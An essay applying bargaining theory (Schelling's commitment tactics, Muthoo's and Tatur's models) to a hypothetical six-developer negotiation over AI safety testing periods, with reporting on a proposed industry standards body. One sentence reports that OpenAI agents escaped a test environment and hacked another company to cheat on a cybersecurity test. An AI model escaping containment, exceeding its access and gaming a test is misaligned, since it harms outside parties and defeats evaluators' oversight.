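# Public red lines and commitment devices in multi-party negotiations over AI safety standards

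## Bargaining over a shared safety standard

In a multi-party negotiation, a red line is one party's public announcement that it will never accept a particular term. A red line can make the other parties give way by convincing them that the party will not or cannot move. It can also lead to deadlock, to a deal that the others sign without that party, or to a retreat that everyone remembers at the next negotiation.

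Economists and political scientists have studied public red lines as a bargaining tactic since the 1950s, often in negotiations between two parties, such as a union and an employer. An AI safety standard is a common rule about how developers test, secure or release their models. The main parties to talks about these standards are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Unlike a union and an employer, they number more than two, and most of the agreements they discuss are voluntary.

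### More for one, or more for all

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) divided bargaining into two parts. In the "efficiency" part, the parties look for changes that leave both of them better off. For example, an insurer pays a client cash instead of repairing the car, which saves the insurer money and makes the client happier. In the "distributional" part, more for one party means less for the other, as when two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one and one of them has to back up. Schelling's essay is about the distributional part.

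All AI developers gain if a shared safety standard makes accidents rarer, including accidents at other companies. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked into another company to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. That incident and others raised concern about how the whole industry tests its models. With a common rule, a cautious firm also need not fear that rivals will overtake it while it spends weeks on testing.

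Any particular rule will burden some developers more than others, though. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree to limit how capable a model they build until they can monitor such models better, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out a problem the same day in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Models process text in chunks called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to predict, so a naive per-token comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit, whatever their real ability. Pachocki did write "perplexity and other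 measurements", and a better metric could probably fix this problem.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Better measurement would not settle his complaint, since he agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

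### Six developers and one number

In a hypothetical case, six frontier developers, A to F, are negotiating a common testing period, which is the number of weeks that outside testers get with a finished model before the public can use it. Each developer has a preferred period, as well as a minimum and a maximum outside which it would rather have no standard.

| Developer | Shortest period it accepts (weeks) | Favourite (weeks) | Longest period it accepts (weeks) |
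|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| D | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| E | 3 | 10 | 24 |
| F | 4 | 12 | 26 |

A depends on frequent releases and would lose more from a thirteenth week than it would gain from the added safety. F, by contrast, thinks a three-week standard would catch very little while persuading governments that the problem was solved, so it would prefer no standard to a three-week one.

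The *bargaining range* is the set of outcomes that every party prefers to no agreement. If $s_i$ is the shortest period developer $i$ accepts and $\ell_i$ the longest, the range runs from $\max_i s_i$ to $\min_i \ell_i$, which is 4 to 12 weeks here. A party's *reservation value* is the worst outcome it still prefers to no agreement. This is 12 weeks for A, which wants a short period, and 4 weeks for F, which wants a long one. These two values set the ends of the range, so the other four developers' limits do not affect it.

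Under this formula, an extra participant can narrow the range but never widen it. A seventh developer that refused anything over 6 weeks would cut the range to 4–6 weeks, and one that refused anything over 3 weeks would eliminate it.

Within the range, A always prefers a shorter period and F a longer one. Any change in the number helps one and hurts the other, so the choice is purely distributional. If they are about to settle on 8 weeks, each knows that the other would have conceded more if it had to, A by going up to 12 and F by going down to 4. Schelling observed that when both sides know the limits of the range, at least one of them would have conceded more at any point in it. "There is no resting place," he wrote. In his account, expectations determine the outcome, and a party concedes because it thinks the other will not.

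The six can still look for joint gains by changing what they bargain over. Suppose A releases one major model and four small updates a year. A flat 8 weeks for each release adds up to 40 weeks of testing. If the standard instead requires 12 weeks for major models and 5 for updates, A's total falls to 32, and F gets its favourite period for the models that worry it most. Both may well prefer this, but the six would then have to negotiate two numbers instead of one.

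The simplest way to even things out would be for F to pay A for the delay. Schelling noted that agreement sometimes depends on such compensation, and that firms may have to forgo it where a payment would be evidence of illegal collusion. A payment between competitors to hold back products would be such evidence. Even coordination without payments meets resistance in the United States. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The parties would therefore probably have to compensate each other mainly by trading concessions on the terms of the standard.

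The table leaves out each party's *outside option*, which is what it gets if it leaves the negotiation. When only two parties bargain, one departure ends the talks, so the outside option is often no deal. With six, A can leave while the other five adopt a standard. A could then release its models weeks before its rivals and still benefit from their caution. That may be better for A than no standard anywhere, and perhaps better than signing. Because the table compares each period only with no standard, it overstates how secure an agreement inside the range would be.

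### Commitments, threats, warnings and promises

A *commitment* is a step that prevents a party from acting differently later, or penalizes it for doing so. Schelling described the tactic as "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His house buyer makes a bet that he will lose if he pays above a certain price. If F could commit to 10 weeks so firmly that signing for less would ruin it, and the others knew this, they would have to choose between 10 weeks and no agreement, and all of them prefer 10 weeks. A *commitment device* is the arrangement that binds the party, such as a contract, a law, or an audience that would punish a retreat.

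Without any such device, F can still say that it will walk out over anything shorter than 10 weeks. This is a *threat*, a declaration that the speaker will do something that harms the other side and that the speaker would rather not do when the time comes. F would prefer 9 weeks to no standard. If A says that it will leave over a 14-week period, A is giving a *warning*, because it would want to leave anyway. Schelling uses the word "threat" in both cases but draws the same distinction by asking whether the speaker would have any incentive to carry out the act.

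A *promise* works like a threat but offers a benefit instead of a harm. E might promise to publish all its test results if the others accept 10 weeks, even though it would rather keep the results to itself once they have signed. Promises and threats both need some commitment behind them, whereas a warning only requires that the others believe the facts. Because the others can't check F's reservation value, F has a strong incentive to present its threat as a warning.

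### What counts as a red line

A *red line* is a limit that a party publicly says it will not allow to be crossed. F draws one if it tells reporters that it will sign nothing shorter than 10 weeks, though its reservation value is still 4. A red line can also sit exactly at the reservation value, in which case the announcement is honest. The wording is the same in both cases, which makes it hard for the other parties to tell whether a red line is the party's real limit.

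A party loses less by retreating from an opening demand than from a red line. If F asks for 14 weeks at the first meeting, the others expect it to haggle, and F loses only five weeks by settling for 9. If F had called 14 weeks a red line, it would lose more than the five weeks, because people had heard it say that it would never come down.

Sincere statements of values can sound like red lines. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* quotes the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, as telling a parliamentary committee in late 2026 that "we are drawing that line in the sand today" and that humans must remain in control of AI. He may mean it, but he names no clause that Britain would refuse to sign, and dozens of different agreements would be compatible with his statement. A negotiator on the other side learns what Burnham cares about but little about which terms he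 would reject.

A technical risk threshold is a rule that a developer must stop or add safeguards when some measurement of a model passes a set value. Pachocki's perplexity limits would be such thresholds. As The Straits Times noted, he did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect, so for now the proposal is an invitation to negotiate. The proposal would become a red line in the bargaining sense if OpenAI declared that it would reject any standard without such a limit. Writers on AI safety often call thresholds "red lines", which makes the two easy to confuse.

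### Who negotiates, and where

Developers settle these questions in more than one venue. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety. Among formal standards organisations, the international bodies ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI, and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting technical standards to support the EU's AI Act.

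Companies also sign pledges at or around international summits, as they did in Seoul in 2024. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The backers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, whose chief had complained of a cartel. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

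Governments negotiate with each other as well. Burnham wants a global agreement on AI ready for leaders to ratify at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

The closest real counterpart to the six developers' problem is a negotiation between the US government and AI companies. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to frontier models before wider release. By July the two sides were discussing voluntary standards with benchmarks and timelines, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). An earlier draft of the order had a much longer review window. Scripps News reported that under the resulting arrangement, companies can submit a model up to 30 days before release, though the government has not published which models qualify or how the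 review works. Thirty days is a little over four weeks, which is close to the outcome developer A wants.

### The talks about a standards body

In 2026 the three best-known frontier developers began to discuss a venue of their own. The idea goes back to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a US-led body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The body would test advanced models before deployment. Industry would provide most of its funding, and the government would oversee it.

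Much of what is public about the talks comes from unnamed people. The Information published the first account, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, in mid-September. People familiar with the matter then told CNN much the same, while the three companies declined to comment or did not reply. The existence of the talks no longer rests on anonymous sources, because OpenAI said on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

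The details are less certain, because the three accounts cited here all draw on one newsroom's sources and so do not confirm each other. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed the tentative name and said her outlet had not verified the report. 李's Chinese summary, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists the planned functions: support for third-party testing before release, rules for reporting incidents, accreditation of auditors, and guidance on how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself or leave that to the US Commerce Department's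 AI centre.

Membership was also unsettled. 李 writes that the planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models (models that anyone can download) in the first round of evaluations, but that the standards might bind them later if their models became capable enough. In the example's terms, a smaller group has fewer reservation values to satisfy and so a wider bargaining range, but it leaves out rivals who never consented to the agreement.

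One of those rivals, Meta, had already shown some influence. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump by phone against a standards body. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that version stalled. Stan says it failed because a draft executive order lacked support inside the administration, while 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both could be true. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree among themselves before the government went further. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that "there's no consensus among them."

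No reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December 2026. On 29 September six companies, including Meta, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and in November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented Pachocki's common limits as a way to further the accord's goals, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns.

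## How a public declaration can win a concession

In the six-developer example, A and F would each accept anything from 4 to 12 weeks. Each knows this about the other, so neither has a reason to give way first. In Schelling's essay, one party breaks this kind of deadlock by changing its own incentives where the other can see it.

### The buyer who bets against himself

In Schelling's example, a man would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he just says that he won't go higher, the seller has little reason to believe him, since he would obviously rather pay $18,000 than lose the house. He could make the house worth only $16,000 to him by moving his business out of the neighbourhood, but then he would gain nothing from the lower price. Instead, he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000.

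At a price of $17,000, he would now spend $22,000, including the forfeit, on a house worth $20,000 to him. He is better off walking away, and the seller can see that. If the seller prefers $16,000 to keeping the house, the buyer gets his price and never pays the forfeit.

The forfeit for paying more than $16,000 has to exceed the $4,000 the buyer gains at that price. With a $3,000 forfeit, he would still gain from buying at any price below $17,000, so the seller could hold out for nearly that much.

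The seller also has to know about the bet. A seller who had not heard of it might hold out for $18,000, and the buyer would have to refuse a price he would gladly have paid before making the bet. A seller who does know about it can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it. The third party wins nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so he may well accept. Schelling suggests betting with several people, because the seller would then have to find and pay all of them.

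Schelling compared commitment to a legal doctrine called the "last clear chance". One driver may lose the ability to prevent a crash before the other does. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, the other driver has to yield if he realises this. A committed bargainer likewise leaves the other side to decide whether there will be a deal.

Schelling argued that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because a party that cannot retreat is in a better position than one that can. This differs from the usual view of bargaining power as money, skill or the ability to withstand losses. He gives the example of a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless the householder gives him $10. The man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because he then seems more likely to carry out the threat.

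Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then saw it used during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, points out that these were mostly between allies, for whom bargaining is a normal way to settle differences. Enemies may disagree about whether to negotiate at all. Frontier developers look more like allies, but only while each wants a standard. F's commitment puts no pressure on a developer that would rather leave than sign.

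### Reputations, mandates and angry members

Few negotiators can find someone to take a bet like the house buyer's. Schelling's essay describes more ordinary substitutes, the simplest of which is a loud public declaration. It works if the speaker would lose an intolerable amount of prestige by backing down, everyone would see it happen, and the other side understands both of these things. F's chief executive might tell reporters that any test shorter than 10 weeks is a sham. If F then agreed to 8 weeks, people would be slower to believe the next limit it announced.

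A negotiator can also arrive with a mandate that nobody can change in time. Schelling's buyer might be an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. When the US executive branch is free to strike the best deal it can, its partners expect it to give way on disputed points. They expect fewer concessions if a statute fixes its position and Congress won't reconvene soon enough to change the law. F could send a negotiator with authority to sign only for 10 weeks or more, but this mandate would be fairly weak if F's board could meet by video call the same afternoon.

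Sometimes the agent has different incentives from the person it represents. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to take a car-accident claim to court more convincingly than a private driver can. The company has to protect its reputation for future claims, while the driver wants to be done with this one.

A third device is an audience that will punish a retreat. Suppose a union wants a wage of $2 and expects the employer to offer $1.60. Before the talks, union officials try to persuade the members that the firm can afford $2, and perhaps that any negotiator who accepts much less is incompetent. The officials might then lose their jobs if they settled for $1.70, so the employer faces a strike that they cannot call off. National delegations do something similar when their public statements stir up opinion at home against any concession. Schelling conceded that an observer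 can seldom tell whether negotiators are doing this deliberately.

Developer F's nearest equivalent to the union members is probably its own staff. If its managers spend months telling researchers that short tests are reckless, some may resign if F then agrees to 8 weeks. This helps F only if A believes they would resign, and F's managers cannot easily calm their staff if A refuses to concede.

All of these devices except the fixed mandate need publicity. Outsiders must learn both what the party first demanded and what it finally accepted, or they won't know that it retreated. They must also be able to compare the two, which is harder if the final text uses a different measure. A party without an audience of its own can therefore defend itself by keeping the talks hidden from the other side's audience. If both sides fear a deadlock, they may agree to keep the talks secret. Google, OpenAI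 and Anthropic have mostly discussed their standards body in private, which makes this kind of commitment harder for any of them to use there. If one of them started at 10 weeks and came down to 8, its customers and staff might never find out.

A party can stake its reputation more credibly if it has many other negotiations. A union that bargains with dozens of plants can say that a concession at one would weaken its position at all the others, while an employer with one plant and one union can't make that argument. The familiar excuse "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else" relies on the same reasoning. Suppose F is also negotiating testing rules in Brussels and Washington, and A is negotiating nowhere else. F can plausibly claim that accepting 6 weeks from A would undermine its position in both places. F can also point to later rounds with A, saying that giving way now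 would teach A to push harder next time.

### What a partial commitment is worth

Most of these devices make retreat more damaging but not impossible. Muthoo (1996) modelled such partial commitments in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*. Two parties simultaneously announce what share of a fixed total they want. Either can later accept less, but then incurs a *concession cost*, a loss for each unit it gives up from its announced share.

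Suppose that A and F negotiate alone over the 4 to 12 week range, and that each values every week in it equally. F gains the number of weeks by which the agreed period exceeds 4, and A gains the number by which it falls short of 12. Let $k_F$ and $k_A$ be their concession costs. If $k_F = 1$, then for each week F retreats, it loses that week plus a penalty worth another week. A has no audience, so $k_A = 0$.

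If the announcements clash, the outcome in Muthoo's model is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains after subtracting any penalty for conceding. Suppose A announces 8 weeks and F announces 8½. Settling at 8½ gives F a gain of 4.5 and A a gain of 3.5, for a product of 15.75. Settling at 8 raises A's gain to 4, but F loses half a week and incurs a half-week penalty, so its gain falls to 3.5 and the product is only 14. The rule therefore gives F the disputed half-week, and F incurs no penalty because it got what it announced.

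F can keep pushing like this for a while, but its advantage shrinks as it goes. Under the Nash rule, a small disputed slice goes to the party that would lose the larger fraction of its gain by giving the slice up. As F's total gain grows, the same slice becomes a smaller fraction of it, while for A it becomes a larger one. A conceded week costs F $1 + k_F$ and costs A $1 + k_A$. The pushing stops when these losses are the same fraction of each party's gain, which happens when the two gains stand in the ratio $(1 + k_F)$ to $(1 + k_A)$. F's share of the range is then

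$$\frac{1 + k_F}{2 + k_F + k_A}.$$

With $k_F = 1$ and $k_A = 0$, F gets two thirds of the eight-week range, and the standard is about 9.3 weeks.

F would do worse by asking for more. Suppose A announces 9⅓ weeks and F announces 10. The rule now settles on 9½ weeks, a small gain for F before any penalty. But F has retreated by half a week and incurs a penalty worth another half, so the deal is worth only as much to it as 9 weeks without a penalty.

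The table works through some other costs.

| F's concession cost | A's concession cost | F's share of the range | Testing period (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4/5 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 8 |

Each extra unit of cost gains F less than the one before. Equal costs also cancel out. If both developers rouse their staff to the same degree, they end up at the same 8 weeks they would have reached anyway, but they now stand to lose a lot more if either misjudges the other.

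The result depends on both parties knowing how much each would lose by retreating. F's managers may not know how many researchers would quit over an 8-week standard, and A knows even less. If A wrongly thinks that F can retreat without loss, it will insist on 8 weeks, and F must then either retreat and take the loss or walk away. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, adds that incompatible commitments can delay or prevent agreement when both sides would lose enough by retreating.

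The model also has only two parties. In a negotiation among six developers, a concession that F wins from A is no use if it makes B leave, and the formula has no term for B's departure.

The model also assumes that the parties keep the deal. F benefits from the extra 1.3 weeks only if A actually waits 9.3 weeks before each release. If A could sign and then quietly test for only 5 weeks, it would lose little by conceding.

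### Asking for too much

Later economists modeled clashing announcements differently. In the first model in Dutta's *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012), each party either sticks to its announcement or accepts the other's and incurs the concession cost, rather than both accepting a compromise set by the Nash rule. If both stick, there is no deal.

In this version, an extreme demand can help the other side. Suppose both developers have a concession cost of 1 and A announces 8 weeks. If F announces 9, A would rather give way than have no standard, because 9 weeks is 3 better than its limit of 12 and the penalty is only 1. If F announces 11½, accepting would gain A only half a week, against a penalty of 3½, so A would rather have no standard. F's demand has therefore turned A's 8-week position into a real commitment. F can still retreat to 8 weeks, for a gain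 of 4 minus a penalty of 3½, which is slightly better for F than no standard. F therefore backs down, and the penalty takes away nearly all of its gain.

A negotiator in this model has to leave the other side enough to make conceding worthwhile. As in Muthoo's model, a higher concession cost helps the side that has it, but this model allows a range of outcomes instead of a single one. When both costs are 1, any testing period between about 6.7 and 9.3 weeks can result from an equilibrium, which is a pair of announcements that neither side would gain by changing alone. If F's cost rises to 3, the range becomes 8.8 to 10.4 weeks. The outcome in Muthoo's model always lies inside the range, which narrows as the costs rise. When both costs are 10, it runs from about 7.8 to 8.2 weeks.

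Within the range, the costs do not determine the number. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) discusses games like this, in which several outcomes would each be stable if everyone expected them. Anything that draws the players' attention to one of those outcomes can make them expect it, which makes it rational to play. A public declaration might therefore win something even if the speaker would lose very little by retreating. If F's "10 weeks" is the only number anybody has mentioned, the talks may settle around it. That depends on nobody else proposing an equally memorable number, and among six developers somebody probably will.

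*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models two parties who can try again with new demands after each failure, but who both lose by waiting. Bargainers who know each other well, and who would drop any plan that was bad for both of them, agree at once. Others may begin with extreme demands and soften them over several rounds. As concession costs become very large, the well-acquainted pair again has only one possible split, which depends on the ratio of the two parties' costs and on how patient each party is. Muthoo explains that patience generally helps a bargainer, so the developer in more of a hurry to have a standard would tend to get one that suits it less.

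In both of Dutta's models, no party incurs a concession cost in equilibrium. The parties either announce compatible demands or, in the repeated version, stick to incompatible ones and wait for the next round. The models therefore poorly describe negotiators who declare a red line and then back down from it.

### Commitments that probably won't hold

In May 2015, Greece's prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, promised that there was "no possibility or chance" of backing down on pensions and labour issues. In July he signed a preliminary deal for an €86 billion rescue package that included pension cuts and labour-market liberalisation. Most observers had not expected his red lines to hold. Tatur, who recounts the episode in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, asks why a government would announce limits that few people believe, and suggests that Greece hoped to shift the starting point for the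 eventual compromise.

In Tatur's model, each party announces a position and tries to bind itself to it. The attempt succeeds with only a small probability, and if it fails, the party is still free to compromise. The other side can see the attempt but not whether it worked. If both parties are free and both choose to compromise, they settle somewhere between their two positions.

Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that F has truly bound itself and a 2 percent chance that A has. If A is not bound, it can insist on its own number or meet F partway. Insisting wins A a little more if F is also free to move, but loses the whole deal in the 4 percent of cases where F is bound. As long as the two positions are close together, that small risk is enough to make A compromise. F faces the same choice but runs half the risk, because A is bound only half as often. If the parties have equal bargaining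 skill and value each week equally, their gains are roughly in proportion to the two probabilities. F again gets about two thirds of the range, or 9.3 weeks, even though its red line is almost certainly not binding. Both parties are bound in fewer than one case in a thousand, and in those cases there is no deal.

So a commitment with little credibility can still be worth making, provided it is more credible than the other side's. A small chance that F is bound matters because A weighs it against the small gain from insisting. Tatur also shows that when the probabilities are very small, it makes no difference whether a bound party faces an absolute bar or a random penalty, as long as the penalty is sometimes high enough.

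The model's exact numbers are not a reliable guide to real negotiations, though. With probabilities as low as 4 and 2 percent, A and F announce positions only about a fifth of a week apart in the model, and real opening positions are often much further apart. In the 2015 wage talks in Baden-Württemberg, also one of Tatur's examples, the union IG Metall demanded a 5.5 percent rise, the employers offered 2.2 percent, and they settled on 3.4 percent. The model accounts for the compromise better than for the size of the gap. Tatur also notes that in an older model, where stubborn parties try to outlast each other, tripling one party's probability of being stubborn has no effect once the probabilities are tiny. Nobody knows what terms Greece would have got if Tsipras had drawn no red lines.

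### Commitment in the laboratory

Experiments can supply that missing comparison, at least for small stakes. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide €12. One player proposed a split and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first announce a minimum share, which the rules prevented them from lowering. A purely selfish responder should announce €10, because the proposer would then get €2 either way.

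The responders committed to only about half of the money. They were also less aggressive than proposers in the ordinary version of the game, who had the same strategic advantage. Chlaß and Miettinen think the most likely reasons are reciprocity and a feeling that both players should have an equal opportunity. Commitment did not cause more breakdowns in this experiment. In the late rounds almost every pair reached a deal, while failures remained common in the ordinary game. A company that answers to investors may feel less restraint than someone dividing €12 in a laboratory, so the even split may not carry over to AI developers.

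Chlaß and Miettinen also describe two earlier experiments. In a 2001 study by Fershtman and Gneezy, players who bargained through delegates did better when the other side could see the delegates' incentives, which fits Schelling's point about agents. In a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, responders chose a minimum and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make retreat irrational, but responders commonly set it too low to bind them.

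## What makes a red line binding

A company that announces a red line decides for itself how hard it will be to retreat, like the responders in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Schelling's essay mentions six conditions for doing this well, in different places. If a party's line fails one of these conditions, the other parties may ignore the line, or the party may end up with no deal.

### Six tests

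The other side has to know about the line before it acts, as with the house buyer's bet. Schelling noted that before the speaker is committed, people can sometimes head off a threat by being unreachable or visibly not believing it. Once the committed threat arrives, "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town". F needs all five developers to have heard the same thing.

Other people must also be able to see whether someone has crossed the line, and whether the party that drew it has responded. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that European countries with sound policies would get more aid and the rest less. But it had not yet set the basic amounts, and setting them would take judgement, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a given country had been rewarded or punished. Schelling thought this made the plan not very believable. When the real concern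 is hard to see, he suggested drawing the line at something visible, such as banning people from carrying a weapon rather than from using one.

Sometimes even the party that drew a red line can't tell whether it has been crossed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes such a case. Anthropic had given up a Pentagon contract over its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. An interviewer later pressed Amodei about the company's possible role in a strike during the US campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. He may have been right, but outsiders had no way to check.

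Nobody at the table should be able to release the party from its commitment. Suppose a party loses $c$ if its audience catches it retreating, the chance of being caught is $p$, and the cheapest way of getting released costs $r$. What holds the party in place is then roughly

$$\min(pc,\; r),$$

and this has to exceed what the party would gain by retreating. Schelling's house buyer stood to forfeit $5,000 if he paid more than $16,000. If there were only a three in four chance that the other bettor would learn the true price, the expected forfeit would be $3,750. The seller could then hold out for nearly $16,250. If the seller could get the bet cancelled for $200, the size of the forfeit would hardly matter.

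A binding line also leaves little to judgement. Once a threat has failed, carrying it out hurts both sides. Schelling warned that if nobody has defined the limit objectively, both sides will want to conclude that it hasn't been reached. F could promise to reject any standard without "adequate testing" and later find almost any testing period adequate.

A red line is more binding if it rests on a principle. Schelling found it hard to imagine a firm commitment to a wage of $2.07½, because the other side could always ask why not $2.02¼. A union that reaches $2.07½ by insisting on matching the cost of living has a better answer. It also has more to lose, since a concession would discredit the principle in its other negotiations. F could demand enough time for outside testers to run a full set of tests twice, and point out that this takes 10 weeks. But people may disagree about what a full set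 of tests is, so a principle can require judgement that a number alone would not. F probably does best to announce the principle and the number together.

Finally, the other parties must be able to concede. In the six-developer example, A prefers no standard to anything over 12 weeks. If F binds itself to 13 weeks, A can believe the commitment and still leave. In a group that needs everyone's agreement, F's line has to stay within the limit of the party least able to concede. Because parties have good reasons to hide their limits, a cautious F would set its line somewhat below its best estimate of A's limit.

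### Clear limits and vague consequences

Schelling wanted a threat to be precise about both the forbidden act and the punishment, but leaders are often precise only about the act. On 4 September 1962, President Kennedy said publicly that the United States had no evidence of offensive Soviet missiles or organised Soviet combat forces in Cuba. If that changed, he warned, "the gravest issues would arise". The Soviet government could tell which deployments were forbidden, but not how Kennedy would respond to them.

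President Kennedy's September 1962 warning against offensive missiles in Cuba didn't specify a response, so he was free to choose one later. In mid-October, American aircraft photographed missile sites there. His advisers discussed everything from diplomacy to an invasion, and he chose a naval blockade. If he had promised air strikes in September, he would have had to launch them or break his word. He still felt bound to act. On 16 October he told his advisers that he should have said the month before that the United States didn't care.

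The same statement covered the missiles and the troops, but the missiles were much easier to see. The Soviet Union had about 41,000 troops in Cuba, far more than American intelligence realised. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles within two weeks of their discovery. Most of the troops left later, probably more because Soviet relations with Fidel Castro had soured than because of American threats. The missiles also mattered more to Washington, so visibility can't fully explain the different outcomes.

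Kennedy also drew his line late. Khrushchev had decided in May to send the missiles, so the September statement could only persuade him to reverse a plan already under way. Kennedy had already seen the photographs when he read the statement aloud to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 18 October.

Governments that threaten economic sanctions also tend to be clearer about the demand than about the punishment. In a dataset covering 1971 to 2000, 74 percent of sanctions threats were specific about the demand and only 47 percent about the consequences. Threats with specific demands succeeded more often, but the specificity may not be the cause, since governments may make specific demands when they expect the other side to comply.

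A negotiator has less room for this kind of vagueness, because the natural response to an unacceptable offer is to refuse to sign. F could still leave open what it would do after refusing. It might publish its own stricter standard, lobby for a law, or stay out, and A would have to consider all three.

Precise limits can also lead negotiators to focus on what is easy to measure. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian nuclear bomb concentrated too much on where to set a red line. He sees this as part of a wider preference for tangible indicators, which in the Cold War drew attention away from what the Soviet government was trying to achieve. An AI developer could likewise comply fully with a 10-week testing period while giving the testers almost no useful access to the model.

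### How a line comes undone

A *loophole* is an event or a reading of the words that frees a party from its commitment. In the 1960s Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968, during talks about buying American fighter jets, its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told US officials that a weapon nobody had tested or announced would not count as introduced. Under that reading, Israel could have a bomb without breaking its promise.

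A party that wants to retreat needs an excuse, because an open concession makes people doubt its next commitment. The other side can supply one. In Schelling's account, a negotiator may try to persuade an opponent that the opponent was never really committed, or make the commitment so unclear that the opponent's audience can't tell whether it has been kept. If party F is ready to accept 8 weeks of testing, party A might point out that testers working in two shifts can do the planned 10 weeks of work in that time. F can then say that it has kept to its principle. A can't boast that F backed down, but it gets the shorter period.

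Negotiators can also add issues until nobody can compare the outcome with the original demand. Schelling's example is a union that demands a certain wage and receives fringe benefits with no clear wage equivalent. Suppose F has insisted on 10 weeks for every release, and the six developers settle on 12 weeks for major models and 5 for updates. F can announce that it won 12 weeks, even though A, which releases one major model and four updates a year, will average only 6.4. This lets F back down without losing face, but if A expects F to do this, A will take the original demand for 10 weeks less seriously.

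A commitment can also fail through the third party that holds it, as in the house buyer's bet. If F's commitment depends on researchers who would resign over a short testing period, A can try to win them over directly, for example by publishing evidence that 8 weeks catches nearly all the problems that 10 weeks would. Schelling observed that if everyone with a stake can be brought into the negotiation, the range of possible deals returns to what it was before the commitment.

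An opponent can also cross the line in small steps. Suppose the six have adopted a 10-week standard, which is worth 6 weeks to F because F counts from its minimum of 4. F has promised to quit if anyone shortens the period, and its departure would end the standard. F would lose the equivalent of 3 weeks in reputation if the public saw it tolerate an open breach. If A announces that it will test for only 6 weeks, staying is worth 2 weeks to F minus the 3 in reputation, so A knows that F is better off quitting.

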